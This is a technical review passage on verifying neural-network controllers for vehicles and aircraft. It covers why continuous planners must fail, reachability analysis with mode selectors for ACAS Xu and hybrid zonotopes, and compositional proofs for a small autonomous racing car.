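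Always choosing the same behaviour becomes unattractive when the range of starts is wider. Lamport considers always waiting for the train and points out that no driver will wait at the crossing if the train is an hour away. A planner that has to be efficient for cars that arrive very early and for cars that arrive late will proceed in some cases and yield in others. If the possible arrival times form a continuous range, the proposition then applies.

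Such a planner must make a discontinuous choice, but it does not need a hierarchy to do so. A single network could compute two scores, y and −y, and the controller could command u = 2 if y ≥ −y and u = −2 otherwise. In the two-second example, this planner is safe from every start. The cart-pole controller in the 2019 competition chose its force this way, and ACAS Xu issues the advisory with the best score. The proposition does not cover these systems because it assumes that the network's output is itself the control input.

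A hierarchy is not sufficient either. The selector network of Liu and colleagues is continuous, and the jump comes from the mapping that turns its output into one of N behaviours. If a designer replaced this mapping with a smooth blend, so that a selector output halfway between "yield" and "proceed" mixed half of each command, the combined planner would be continuous again and the collision would return. The main advantage of a hierarchy is that each low-level planner's commands can change gradually, with a small Lipschitz constant, because the jump happens when the system switches between planners.

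Lamport's principle leads to a deeper objection, which also applies to the hierarchy. He argues that every physical mechanism, including a computer, is continuous, so no device can make a discrete choice from a continuous input within a guaranteed time. In rare cases, a circuit reading a changing signal gets stuck between 0 and 1. With a well-designed circuit, however, the chance that it is still stuck falls exponentially with the time it has to settle, and engineers can make that chance negligible compared with other faults. Treating the selector as truly discontinuous is therefore a reasonable idealization.

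### The same obstruction in control theory

Control theorists had studied the problem long before anyone verified neural planners, usually for a robot that has to reach a target without a deadline. Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, illustrates it with a dog trying to reach a cat behind an obstacle. The dog can pass on the left or on the right, so its rule for choosing a direction must change abruptly somewhere. He derives this from a theorem of John Milnor. If a smooth rule of motion draws every point of a region stably towards a single target, that region must have the same overall shape as ordinary space, which has no holes. A plane with an obstacle cut out has a hole, so no such rule can bring the dog to the cat from every starting point.

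Robot designers came close with navigation functions. A navigation function assigns a height to every position, with its only minimum at the target and its maximum along the obstacles, and the robot moves downhill. In *Robot Navigation Functions on Manifolds with Boundary*, Koditschek and Rimon (1990) constructed these functions for spaces with any finite number of spherical obstacles. *Feedback-Based Mobile Robot Navigation in 3-D Environments Using Artificial Potential Functions* (2026) still describes the guarantee as covering almost any start. The exceptions come from saddle points, where the slope is zero but the height is not at a minimum. *Hybrid Feedback for Affine Nonlinear Systems with Application to Global Obstacle Avoidance* (2023) credits the 1990s work with showing that each obstacle produces at least one saddle point. A robot that starts at one of the excluded positions stops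 at a saddle point and never reaches the target, but it does not collide.

A deadline widens this exception from the dividing line itself to a band around it, as in the two-second example. Near a saddle, the robot's distance y from the line grows roughly as ẏ = λy, so it needs ln(1/|y|)/λ seconds to get 1 metre away. If it has only T seconds, every start with |y| < e^(−λT) fails.

Lamport makes a similar comparison using a driver who approaches a tree in the middle of the road. If the driver has to keep up speed, the car will hit the tree from some starting states. If the car may slow down depending on how directly it is heading for the tree, it can always stop in time, although it may then stay there arbitrarily long. The third condition of the connectedness proof no longer holds when stopping is allowed, because the cars stopped in front of the tree connect those that pass on the left with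 those that pass on the right.

A collision can be unavoidable even when the unsafe set does not separate the two sides. Lamport's example is an aeroplane that cannot stop and has to pass a balloon. It can go left, right, above or below, and these options are all connected in the vertical plane through the balloon. If the aeroplane starts far enough out, on the edge of a large rectangle, it passes the balloon on the side where it started. The positions at which it passes, taken over all starts on that edge, form a closed loop around the balloon. As the rectangle shrinks to a point, the loop does too, continuously, so at some stage it has to cross the balloon. A planner that steers continuously in three dimensions therefore has the same problem, even though it never makes a simple left-or-right decision.

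A discontinuous decision may be necessary even without an obstacle. Sontag considers a shopping cart that can roll forwards and turn but cannot slide sideways. If the target is directly to its side, the cart must first turn clockwise or anticlockwise. Roger Brockett's 1983 theorem shows that no continuous rule based only on the current state can bring such a cart stably to its target. Kvalheim and Koditschek extend the theorem from reaching targets to avoiding dangerous states in *Necessary conditions for feedback stabilization and safety* (2021). For a simple model of a wheeled robot, they identify bounded regions where no continuous rule can steer the robot immediately inwards from every state on the edge. They hope to save engineers from using computing time to search for safety certificates that cannot exist.

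A continuous rule that also depends on time can be enough for the cart. It does not help a car with a deadline, because the connectedness proof holds even if the planner uses a different continuous rule at every control step.

Control theorists also had a remedy that resembles a hierarchical planner. In *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback*, Berkane, Bisoffi and Dimarogonas (2021) add a discrete variable m to the controller of a point-like vehicle that can move in any direction. When m = 0, the vehicle heads straight for the target. When m = 1 or m = −1, it keeps a constant distance from the obstacle and moves round it towards one of two auxiliary points. They prove that the vehicle reaches its target from any starting point in the free space and never hits an obstacle. The proof holds in two or more dimensions and for any number of non-overlapping ellipsoidal obstacles.

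The controller remembers m and changes it at different thresholds in each direction, a technique called hysteresis. Without this memory, arbitrarily small measurement noise can hold a vehicle near the boundary between the two choices, as Sanfelice, Messina and colleagues proved in *Robust hybrid controllers for continuous-time systems with applications to obstacle avoidance*. The proof by Berkane and colleagues relies on explicit formulas for the thresholds and for the motion in each mode. A trained selector has no such formulas, so a verifier has to compute which modes it might choose.

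## Computing reachable states when a network chooses the mode

Liu and colleagues published a way to do this in 2022, together with their hierarchical planner. At each control step, their verifier holds a set R that contains every state the car could be in. It then does the following:

- It bounds the selector's output over R.
- It lists every mode that an output within those bounds would select.
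- It propagates the whole of R through the control step under each listed low-level planner.
- It takes the union of the results as the new R.

Propagating R under one planner works as it does for a system with a single network. The hierarchy adds the list of modes, and the precision of that list limits the precision of the proof.

### Bounding the selector

The verifier replaces the selector μ with a polynomial and an error interval. For a single input x, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the Bernstein polynomial of degree d is

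B(x) = Σ μ(k/d) · C(d, k) · xᵏ(1 − x)ᵈ⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0, 1, …, d,

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from d. Writing it down requires only the network's values at d + 1 evenly spaced points. With several inputs the points form a grid, so degree 2 in each of the left turn's five variables takes 3⁵ = 243 evaluations.

The verifier also needs an error bound ε such that μ(x) lies between B(x) − ε and B(x) + ε everywhere on R. If μ has one input and Lipschitz constant L on the rescaled interval, ε = L/(2√d) always suffices. A steep selector therefore requires a high degree or a small set to keep ε small. Halving the set halves L after rescaling, which halves this bound. Achieving the same reduction by raising the degree requires quadrupling it.

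The neuron from the earlier toy example, μ(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) on [0, 1], can serve as a selector. Its values at 0, 0.5 and 1 are 0, 0 and 1, so the polynomial of degree 2 is x². The largest error is 0.25, at x = 0.5. Since x² lies in [0, 1], the verifier bounds the output by [−0.25, 1.25], although the true range is [0, 1]. Suppose outputs below −0.1 mean "stop", outputs above 0.5 mean "proceed", and those in between mean "yield". This selector never chooses "stop", but the verifier cannot rule it out and must also compute the reachable states of a stopping car. If the verifier splits the interval at 0.5, μ is a straight line on each half, so the polynomial matches it exactly and the verifier can rule out "stop".

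When a selector computes one score per mode and picks the highest, bounding each score separately can leave in modes that the selector would never pick, because the bounds lose the relationship between the scores. For example, suppose the score for "proceed" is x + 0.2 and the score for "yield" is x, so the selector always picks "proceed". For x in [0, 1], the scores have the ranges [0.2, 1.2] and [0, 1], which overlap, so a verifier that compares the ranges keeps both modes. Bounding the difference between the scores, which is always 0.2, rules out "yield".

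### Splitting and merging the set

Bounds are tighter on small sets, so Liu and colleagues' verifier divides the current set into grid cells of size δ and propagates each cell separately for n control steps. If the computation for a cell runs out of time or memory, or becomes too inaccurate, the verifier divides that cell again with half the spacing. It then merges the results from all the cells into one set, adds this set to the states reached so far, and starts the next round by dividing the merged set into cells again.

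The loop returns "safe" once the whole current set lies inside a goal set, provided that nothing reached so far overlaps the unsafe set. If there is an overlap, it stops and returns "uncertain". The number of rounds is unlimited, so the loop runs forever if some trajectories never enter the goal set and none comes near the unsafe set.

Merging keeps the number of pieces from multiplying each round. Splitting still takes a lot of computation when many variables are uncertain, because halving the spacing in all five dimensions turns one cell into 32. At the start of the left-turn tests, only position and speed are uncertain, so one cell turns into four. Merging also loses track of which cell a state came from and, unless the verifier stores it separately, which planner was active there.

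### What the soundness proof assumes

Liu and colleagues prove by contradiction that their computed set contains every reachable state. Suppose it misses one, and consider the first control step in which this happens. The actual state x′ at the start of that step is still in the computed set. The selector picks some planner κ′ at x′. The bounds on the selector hold for every state in the set, including x′, so κ′ is on the verifier's list of possible planners. The verifier has therefore propagated the whole set under κ′, and the result contains the actual trajectory during that step, which contradicts the assumption.

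This argument assumes that the planner active during the step is the one the selector would choose at x′, which is true if every control step is a trigger. But in the same paper, a planner stays active until the next trigger, and the designer can make triggers arbitrarily rare.

Suppose the selector chose "yield" at the last trigger, and the car has since slowed enough that the selector would now choose "stop" from every state in the computed set. The next trigger is still a second away, so the car keeps yielding. A verifier that consults the selector now would list only the stop planner, and the car's real trajectory could leave the computed set. The method might then call an unsafe car safe, so it would be unsound.

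The verifier can avoid this by tracking pairs (q, R) of a mode and a set. Between triggers, it propagates R under planner κ_q and keeps q fixed. At a trigger, it bounds the selector over R and replaces the pair with one pair (q′, R) for every mode q′ that the bounds allow. If it cannot determine whether a trigger occurs, which may happen when the rule depends on the state, it must keep both the old pair and the new ones. The proof by contradiction then works again for the claim that one of the pairs always has the car's actual mode as q and its actual state in R.

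In their experiments with a single trigger, Liu and colleagues say they compute each behaviour's reachable sets independently after the selector's one decision. This amounts to carrying pairs, so the gap in the general proof does not undermine those results. They do not explain how a set passes from one planner to another in their experiment with several triggers.

### The left-turn and merging experiments

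Liu and colleagues verified the hierarchical planner in three cases. The table lists them alongside the left-turn test that the single planner failed. In the left-turn cases, the car starts at t = 6 seconds with a speed between 10.50 and 10.51 metres per second.

| Case | Initial position | Unsafe set | Selector runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn, single planner | −60.4 to −60.3 m | 4.5 to 14 m, from t = 14 to 16 | no selector | Unsafe; simulated collisions |
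| Left turn, hierarchical planner | −64.35 to −64.05 m | 4.5 to 14 m, from t = 14 to 16 | once | Safe |
| Left turn, hierarchical planner with updated prediction | −60.0 to −59.7 m | 4.5 to 14 m; window narrows from 13–21 to 20–21 | several times | Safe |
| Highway merging, hierarchical planner | Car at 0 m, truck 23.5 to 24.5 m behind | Gap of 19.75 m or less while the car is between 80 and 110 m | once | Safe |

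In the second case, the initial set was meant to include starts from which the car should proceed and starts from which it should yield. The bounds on the selector were loose enough to allow stopping too, so the verifier followed all three behaviours. From t = 10 to t = 16, the computed set has three separate parts, none of which overlaps the unsafe set.

The two planners' initial sets are more than 3.5 metres apart, and the hierarchical planner's set is three times as wide, so this is not a controlled comparison. No case tests whether the hierarchical planner would succeed from the starts where the single planner collided, with the same predicted window. The connectedness argument does not depend on this comparison, and it implies that a continuous planner must fail if it uses both behaviours here.

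The second case was also easier than it looks, because a car that held its speed would be at least 19.65 metres along its path when the oncoming vehicle arrived, more than five metres past the crossing area. The experiment shows that the verifier can follow three branches and verify that all of them are safe, but the car would have been safe without branching.

The selector has a better reason to run again when the prediction is updated. The car's first prediction for the other vehicle is a window from t = 13 to t = 21. At constant speed, the car would still be up to half a metre short of leaving the crossing area at t = 13. One second later, the window changes to 15–21, and the car would clear the area almost two seconds before the window starts. Further updates at one-second intervals move the start to 17, 19 and 20.

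The proof covers only this schedule of updates. In the general model the window may narrow in many ways, and how a car's prediction will change on the road is not known in advance. To cover every schedule, the verifier would have to treat the ends of the window as uncertain quantities and propagate them with the position and speed.

Liu and colleagues report that the reachable set was significantly larger here than in the case with one trigger, because it includes trajectories that switch between planners. They expect more frequent triggers to let the car adapt sooner, but also to enlarge the set and give the verifier more work. Their explanation for the larger set is plausible, but the initial position and the predicted window also differ between the two cases, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the triggers. They give no running times.

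The merging result depends on the 19.75-metre gap, and nothing in the paper indicates that this number was fixed in advance. The problem statement leaves the threshold unspecified, and 19.75 first appears with the results, in "an example of" an unsafe set. The verifier can also choose the stretch of road, because the definition counts the system as safe if the gap exceeds the threshold throughout some stretch before the side road ends at 150 metres. Since the vehicles start at least 23.5 metres apart, any planner satisfies this over the first few metres, including the single planner that Liu and colleagues classify as unsafe. The informative part of the result is that the hierarchical planner provably keeps more than 19.75 metres from the truck between 80 and 110 metres, whether it merges ahead or behind.

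### Two branches that should not be mixed

The obstacle example shows how a verifier that mixes branches can fail to prove a safe system safe. The vehicle starts with its sideways position y in [−1, 1], and the obstacle fills [−1, 1] two seconds later. If the selector chooses "right" when y ≥ 0 and "left" otherwise, and the two planners command sideways speeds of 2 and −2 respectively, the vehicle avoids the obstacle from every starting position.

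The selector can choose either mode, depending on where in the initial set the system starts. If the verifier applies each mode to the whole set, as in the 2022 method, it obtains [1, 3] for "right" and [−3, −1] for "left" after one second. These over-approximate the true sets, [2, 3] and [−3, −2], because the selector chooses "right" only in the right half of the initial set and "left" only in the left half. The sets the verifier computes for the next second depend on how it stores the two branches.

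| Treatment after one second | Sets after one second | Sets after two seconds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep each branch with its mode | right [1, 3], left [−3, −1] | right [3, 5], left [−5, −3] | Safe |
| Merge and apply both modes to everything | [−3, 3] | [−5, 5] | Uncertain |
| Merge, then cut at the selector's boundary | right [0, 3], left [−3, 0] | right [2, 5], left [−5, −2] | Safe |

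The false alarm in the second row occurs because the merged set allows combinations of position and mode that no real vehicle has. For example, it allows a vehicle at y = 1 to steer left at full speed, which would take it to −1 and into the obstacle. These false combinations are a bigger problem than the filled gap between −1 and 1. Even if the verifier stored the exact union of [−3, −1] and [1, 3], applying both modes to both pieces would still produce states inside the obstacle.

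Cutting restores the link between position and mode. It is valid only if the selector runs again at that moment, since otherwise the active mode depends on an earlier position. With a neural selector, the verifier may be able to locate the boundary only approximately, but that can be enough. Suppose it places the boundary somewhere in [−0.1, 0.1]. It then applies "right" to [−0.1, 3] and "left" to [−3, 0.1], so the overlap goes through both planners. The results are [1.9, 5] and [−5, −1.9], still well clear of the obstacle. They would remain clear for any uncertainty below 1 on either side.

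### How quickly branches multiply

Tracking every branch separately soon becomes impractical. If the selector's bounds allow all three modes at each of ten triggers, the verifier has to follow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 mode sequences, the same number that the pilot's choices allow in VerticalCAS. With twenty triggers, there are about 3.5 billion sequences.

A compromise is to merge only sets that share a mode. Each trigger then turns at most three pairs into nine, and merging brings them back to at most three, so the work grows linearly with the number of triggers. In the obstacle example, this rule never combines the two branches, and the proof succeeds. The rule can still lose precision when cars with different histories end up in the same mode. Suppose one car has been proceeding all along and another, 30 metres behind it, has just switched from yielding to proceeding. A single interval that covers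 both also covers the 30 metres between them, where there may be no car.

### Following the advisories of ACAS Xu

Researchers had used this compromise before 2022 on ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The system has 45 networks, according to *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early exact verifier for ReLU networks. Each network takes five inputs and scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

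In aircraft collision avoidance, the previous advisory serves as the mode, so a verifier has to bound the active network's outputs to find which modes can come next. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) combined bounds on the networks with bounds on aircraft motion to check whether a collision is reachable. Clavière and colleagues later pointed out that this method explores the whole state space, including states that no encounter leads to, and proposed following only the reachable states.

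Their verifier stores pairs of a box and an advisory, where the box gives an interval for each of the five state variables. For each pair, the verifier encloses the aircraft's motion over the next second under the current advisory, using ten smaller time steps to keep the boxes tight. In parallel, it selects the network for this advisory and computes an interval for each of the five scores. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, so the verifier drops an advisory only if that advisory's lowest possible score is above the highest possible score of another. It then creates a new pair for each remaining advisory. Because it compares separate score intervals, it may keep some advisories that the network would never issue, as in the example with x + 0.2 and x.

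In the worst case, each pair produces five new pairs at each step, which would give about 95 trillion pairs after the 20 steps of the analysis. Clavière and colleagues therefore limit the number of pairs. When there are too many, the verifier takes the two boxes with the same advisory whose centres are closest and replaces them with the smallest box that contains both. It never merges boxes with different advisories. Their experiment used a limit of five, the lowest possible, so each step began with at most five boxes, some of which might share an advisory.

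Such coarse merging works only if the initial boxes are small. Clavière and colleagues divided the circle on which the intruder first appears into 629 arcs of 80 feet, and the possible headings on each arc into 316 ranges, which makes 198,764 separate problems. When a proof failed, the verifier halved the initial box along three dimensions and tried the eight pieces, repeating this at most once.

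The verifier proved safety for 90.3% of the initial states in about 12 days on a machine with 24 processor cores. The remaining 9.7% are undecided because the method does not search for actual collisions. Coverage was about 75% for intruders from the front left or front right, and between 85% and 100% for those from other directions. Clavière and colleagues suggest switching to a more robust controller whenever an encounter begins in a state that was not proved safe.

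### Rounding the selector's input

Another way to deal with an uncertain selector is to change it so that its choice is easy to determine. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* adds a step that rounds the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they enter the network. The network then gives the same advisory everywhere within a grid cell, so the verifier can find that advisory by running the network once, without the spurious modes that loose bounds can add.

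The verifier starts from the collision states and works backwards. For a given set of states and the advisory that led there, it computes where the aircraft were a second earlier. For each of the five networks that might have been active, it then keeps only the cells in which that network issues the required advisory. If some cells drop out, the verifier cuts the set along the cell boundaries, as with the cut at y = 0 in the obstacle example. If these steps lead back to an initial state, with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, the verifier has found a possible collision.

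Over the full range of speeds, this search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the collision also occurred in the original system without rounding. In one case the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the networks turned it back. These results do not conflict with the proof by Clavière and colleagues, because the encounters begin much farther away than those in the proof and mostly involve a slow aircraft and a fast intruder.

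For an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the verifier proved the rounded system safe in about 32 minutes, after checking 3.7 million cases. The proof covers the aircraft's positions only at one-second intervals. It does not apply to the original networks, which take unrounded inputs and may issue a different advisory near a cell boundary, so a designer who wants to rely on the proof has to install the rounding step in the aircraft. The method works for networks of any size or type because it only runs them.

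Random testing was a poor substitute for the backward search. A batch of 1.5 million simulations found an average of 17 collisions in encounters at equal altitude, but only 0.07, or about one collision per 14 batches, when the altitude difference was changing. The backward search found a collision with changing altitude difference in which the own aircraft was flying at 964.1 feet per second. The highest own-aircraft speed in any such collision found by 150 million simulations was 343 feet per second.

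### Combining a network verifier with a hybrid-system tool

In *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*, Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues build a similar analysis from two existing tools. The network verifier nnenum determines which advisories are possible from a set of states. It starts with a quick over-approximation and, if that is too loose, splits the set at individual ReLU neurons until the answer is exact. Verse, a library for systems with several decision-making agents, then propagates the set under each possible advisory. A queue holds the combinations of sets and advisories still to be processed. The paper doesn't describe merging sets, so the queue could grow exponentially if more than one advisory is possible at many steps.

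They tried two encounters, varying the aircraft's starting position along a line from −1,000 to 1,000. In the first, which lasted 96 seconds, none of the computed tubes of trajectories met the intruder's path, and they asserted that the system was safe. In the second, which had faster aircraft and lasted 100 seconds, about half of the tubes crossed the intruder's predicted path. A crossing does not prove a collision, because the aircraft may pass the same point at different times.

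The "safe" result is weaker than a proof using Clavière and colleagues' method. Verse uses simulations to estimate how far neighbouring trajectories can drift apart, and the estimate is only probably approximately correct, a statistical guarantee that leaves some chance of error. Puthumanaillam and colleagues also model sensor noise with a Gaussian distribution, which is unbounded, so no bounded set can contain every possible reading.

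### Holding many branches in one set

All these methods keep a list of simple sets and merge some of them when the list becomes too long. A hybrid zonotope is a single mathematical object that can describe many separate pieces at once. It consists of all points

Gᶜξᶜ + Gᵇξᵇ + c

where each entry of the vector ξᶜ can be any number from −1 to 1, each entry of ξᵇ is either −1 or 1, and the two vectors satisfy a system of linear equations Aᶜξᶜ + Aᵇξᵇ = b. The continuous entries stretch out a shape with flat sides, and the binary entries move it to different places. The equations trim the pieces and can rule out some combinations altogether. With n binary entries there are up to 2ⁿ pieces. As Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems*, note, such a set can therefore be non-convex or fall into disconnected parts.

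In the obstacle example, one continuous and one binary entry are enough. The initial positions are y = 0.5ξᵇ + 0.5ξᶜ, which gives [0, 1] for ξᵇ = 1 and [−1, 0] for ξᵇ = −1. The selector chooses "right" in the first case and "left" in the second, so the command is u = 2ξᵇ. After one second y = 2.5ξᵇ + 0.5ξᶜ, and after two seconds y = 4.5ξᵇ + 0.5ξᶜ. Because ξᵇ records the mode, the two branches stay separate, and the last expression gives exactly the true reachable sets, [4, 5] and [−5, −4].

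Hybrid zonotopes remain hybrid zonotopes under the operations that a verifier needs. For example, the union of two hybrid zonotopes is also a hybrid zonotope, and *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (2022) gives formulas for it. A hybrid zonotope can also represent a ReLU network exactly. According to *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023), a network with N neurons takes 4N continuous entries, N binary entries and 3N equations. Each neuron's binary entry can record whether it is on or off.

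Siefert, Bird and colleagues (2023), in *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition*, extend the approach to nonlinear plants. They break the plant's equations into functions of one or two variables and enclose each function in flat pieces. For example, they replace the sine function between −4 and 4 with 20 short segments and an allowance for the error. From these pieces and a description of the controller, they build a set Φ of all pairs (x, x′) in which x′ can follow x after one time step. To compute the next reachable set, the verifier keeps the pairs whose x lies in the current set and collects their x′ values.

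Siefert and colleagues say that older methods can need exponentially many convex sets because of guard crossings. With their method, the memory needed for the reachable set grows only linearly with time. Their examples include VerticalCAS, the competition benchmark with nine networks. They say other leading methods need simplifying assumptions to handle it.

The number of branches is still exponential, however. To check whether a hybrid zonotope overlaps the unsafe set, the verifier must solve a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some variables can take only discrete values. This can take exponential time in the worst case. Two binary entries per trigger can encode three modes, so 20 entries describe all 59,049 sequences from ten triggers. The solver may rule out most of these sequences in large groups, or it may have to check a great many of them. The networks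 add far more binary entries than the modes do. A single ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons, so it needs 300 binary entries each time it runs.

More recent work applies hybrid zonotopes to other tasks. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses them during training, and *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses them for controllers with internal memory. Such a controller resembles a hierarchical planner between triggers, since its next command depends on information stored in its memory as well as on the current state of the plant.

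If the selector and all the low-level planners are ReLU networks, one hybrid zonotope could in principle describe the whole planner exactly. The selector decides by comparing scores, which is a linear condition, and a binary entry can switch each planner on or off. The verifier would then not need a list of branches or a rule for merging them. Whether this would be faster than keeping one box per mode depends on how efficiently the solver handles the binary entries.

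## Proving each mode and each handover separately

A car controlled ten times a second takes 36,000 control steps in an hour of laps. Following one reachable set through all of them would be hard, because overestimation carries forward and each uncertain choice of mode adds branches. Even a successful proof would cover only that one track. *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) instead divides tracks into segments, then proves that the car gets safely through each kind of segment and always leaves it in a state from which it can start the next. This approach adapts Hoare logic, a method for proving computer programs correct piece by piece.

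### The conditions and the induction

In their model, the mode is the kind of segment the car is in, such as a straight or a left turn. Each mode has a pre-region, the set of continuous states the car may be in when it enters the segment, and a post-region, the set it must be in when it leaves. The mode changes as soon as the car reaches the end of a segment. Any kind of segment may come next, since the track is not known in advance.

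The proof needs four conditions:

- Every initial state lies in the pre-region of its mode.
- The mode changes at every state in a post-region.
- From every state in a mode's pre-region, the car reaches that mode's post-region in finite time, without entering an unsafe state and without changing mode earlier (the mode condition).
- Every mode change from a post-region puts the car in the pre-region of the new mode (the handover condition).

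Ivanov and colleagues call the first two "compatibility conditions". Their method enforces both when it constructs the regions, so only the other two conditions need to be checked.

Safety then follows by induction. The car starts in the pre-region for its first segment. If it enters a segment in the pre-region for that kind of segment, then by the mode condition it safely reaches the post-region, where the mode changes. By the handover condition, it is then in the next segment's pre-region. The car is therefore safe in every segment, whatever their order. The mode condition has to rule out earlier mode changes because the handover condition covers only changes from a post-region.

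An induction over segments can fail to cover all future time if the segments keep getting shorter. If the first took one second, the next half a second, the next a quarter and so on, infinitely many segments would fit into two seconds, and the proof would cover only those two seconds. Theorists call this Zeno behaviour. The racing car cannot behave this way, because its speed is limited and it has to drive the length of each segment.

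The same induction proves that the car keeps completing segments. A car that stayed safe by stopping would violate the mode condition.

Ten segments, each one of five kinds, can form 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 different sequences, but the proof needs only five mode conditions and 25 handover checks. The handover checks take little computation because the regions are boxes and a handover only changes the coordinates in which the model describes the car, so linear programming can settle each one.

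### Regions that fit together

As a toy example, suppose that only the car's distance x, in centimetres, to the right of the middle of the track matters. A straight takes x to 0.5x, and a turn takes it to 0.5x + 3. If both modes have the pre-region [0, 6], a straight leads to [0, 3] and a turn to [3, 6]. Both results lie within the pre-region of whichever mode comes next, so the handover condition holds for every sequence. The smaller pre-region [0, 4] fails because a turn takes 4 to 5, which is outside it.

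Now suppose the verifier overestimates each result by 0.5 at both ends. For [0, 6], it computes [−0.5, 3.5] and [2.5, 6.5], which both extend outside the region. The region [−1, 7] works, since it contains both computed results, [−1, 4] and [2, 7]. The error does not accumulate over a long track, because the proof for each segment starts again from the whole pre-region.

This depends on the controllers bringing the car back towards the middle. If a turn took x to x + 3 instead, the car would move 3 centimetres further out with every turn, and no bounded region would satisfy the handover condition. The training therefore rewarded the racing car for driving near the middle before and after most turns.

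Ivanov and colleagues infer the boxes from simulated runs. Their algorithm starts with boxes that contain the initial states and simulates the car from random points in them. If a run ends outside the next box, the algorithm enlarges that box to include the end point. In the toy example, the region would start at x = 0 and grow to [0, 3], then [0, 4.5], then [0, 5.25], approaching [0, 6]. The algorithm uses runs that hit a wall to identify states that a pre-region must not contain. If the smallest box that includes all the required points also includes one of these states, the algorithm reports failure.

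The regions found by simulation are only candidates, and a verifier then has to prove the mode condition for them. For this step, the boxes were made slightly larger to allow for overestimation. The whole procedure was repeated three or four times with different training rewards until a proof succeeded. The result therefore shows that a specialist can find a provable controller, but not how often an ordinary trained controller would pass.

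### A selector that may be wrong

The car cannot observe its mode directly. Its laser scanner measures distances only up to five metres, so at the start of a sharp turn, the corner may be out of range and the readings may look like those from a straight section. The learned selector may then pick the wrong low-level planner.

The mode condition therefore has to hold for the whole controller, meaning the selector together with all the low-level planners. A proof that the planner for sharp right turns drives safely through them would cover only cars whose selector never made a mistake. In the simulations, the selector sometimes picked the wrong mode far from a turn, then switched to the right one as the car came closer. A proof for the whole controller allows such mistakes as long as the car still reaches the post-region safely.

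Within each segment, the verifier therefore has to follow every planner that the selector might choose, as in Liu and colleagues' method. In the 2021 study, Verisig had already carried reachable sets through a learned selector's decisions by representing each possible choice as a separate mode. Liu and colleagues' method needs no pre-regions or post-regions, so it also suits a manoeuvre that does not divide into segments.

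The selector consists of six small networks. One, the entry predictor, determines the kind of segment the car is entering. The other five are exit detectors, one for each kind of segment. At every control step, the exit detector for the current choice reads the laser distances. If it detects an exit, the entry predictor makes a new choice. Otherwise, the choice stays the same. The exit detectors are in effect a learned trigger rule, and they also help correct mistakes. If the entry predictor wrongly chooses "straight" in a left turn, the detector for straights should detect an exit at the next step, and the entry predictor then chooses again.

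The theorem concerns a controller whose command depends only on the current observation, but this selector also stores its last choice. Two cars could enter a segment in the same position and steer differently because their selectors had stored different choices. The induction holds only if the proof for each segment starts from every choice the selector might have stored on entry. Ivanov and colleagues include this memory in the model they give to the verifier, but they do not state which stored choices their proofs start from.

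### The racing-car proofs

The study uses a simulation model of the F1/10, a small autonomous racing car. The state is the car's two-dimensional position, heading and speed. The throttle is constant, which gives a top speed of 2.4 metres per second, and a network sets the steering angle ten times a second. The track is 1.5 metres wide and consists of straights and left and right turns of 90 and 120 degrees.

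The controller uses only 21 of the 1,081 rays in a full laser scan, because the verification work can grow exponentially with the number of rays. Ivanov and colleagues trained only two low-level networks, one for each of the two right turns. For left turns the car mirrors the readings and the steering command, and on straights it uses the network for 90-degree turns. They still had to verify left turns separately, because the selector does not treat left and right symmetrically.

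The table gives their averages per proof for the turns. Only the "delay" columns account for the time between two readings.

| Turn | Branches, delay | Hours, delay | Hours spent on networks, delay | Branches, no delay | Hours, no delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° right | 8.2 | 5.8 | 0.31 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 90° left | 6.8 | 7.1 | 0.35 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 120° right | 12.2 | 12.2 | 0.58 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
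| 120° left | 14.6 | 11.4 | 0.53 | 2.2 | 2.9 |

With the delay, each turn required 1,000 proofs, one for each small piece of the pre-region. Some proofs had more than 70 branches and took over 60 hours.

Propagating sets through the networks took about 5% of the time. Following the car's motion and laser readings along all the branches took the rest. Dividing the average hours by the average number of branches gives between 0.7 and 1.3 hours per branch in all eight cases, so the number of branches explains most of the difference between a two-hour proof and a twelve-hour one.

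The proof branches when the selector might make more than one choice or a ray might hit more than one wall. The study does not report how many branches each cause produced, but rays alone can produce many. *Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) had verified a single network, without a selector, on a track with only 90-degree right turns. Its proofs also branched because of the rays, and the network accounted for roughly 10% of the verification time. Verisig could handle at most about 40 rays.

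The 2021 study also includes a simpler version in which the controller receives the car's exact position and the true mode. Its proofs for turns averaged fewer than two branches and took under five minutes each, even though the pre-region was 30 centimetres wide. This version also used networks with fewer inputs, so branching may not explain the whole difference.

Straights needed a different argument because they can have any length above a minimum. The verifier proved that the car enters a set of headings, speeds and distances from the wall, and that it then always returns to this set further along the track. The car may leave the set in between, but it stays safe. On a long straight, the laser readings do not depend on how far the car has driven, so one proof of this return covers every length. That proof took about two and a half minutes, and 20 more proofs showed that the car enters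 the set in the first place.

### What the sampling delay cost

In the theorem, the controller can react the moment the car enters a new segment. A real controller reads the laser every 0.1 seconds, and at 2.4 metres per second the car travels 0.24 metres between readings. Ivanov and colleagues therefore added 0.25 metres of uncertainty along the track to the pre-region.

To keep the computed sets small, they cut the pre-region into steps of 5 millimetres, both across and along the track. The extra 0.25 metres makes 50 steps, so the number of pieces for each turn rose from 20 to 1,000. The average proof also took about three and a half times as long, because larger uncertainty leads to more branches.

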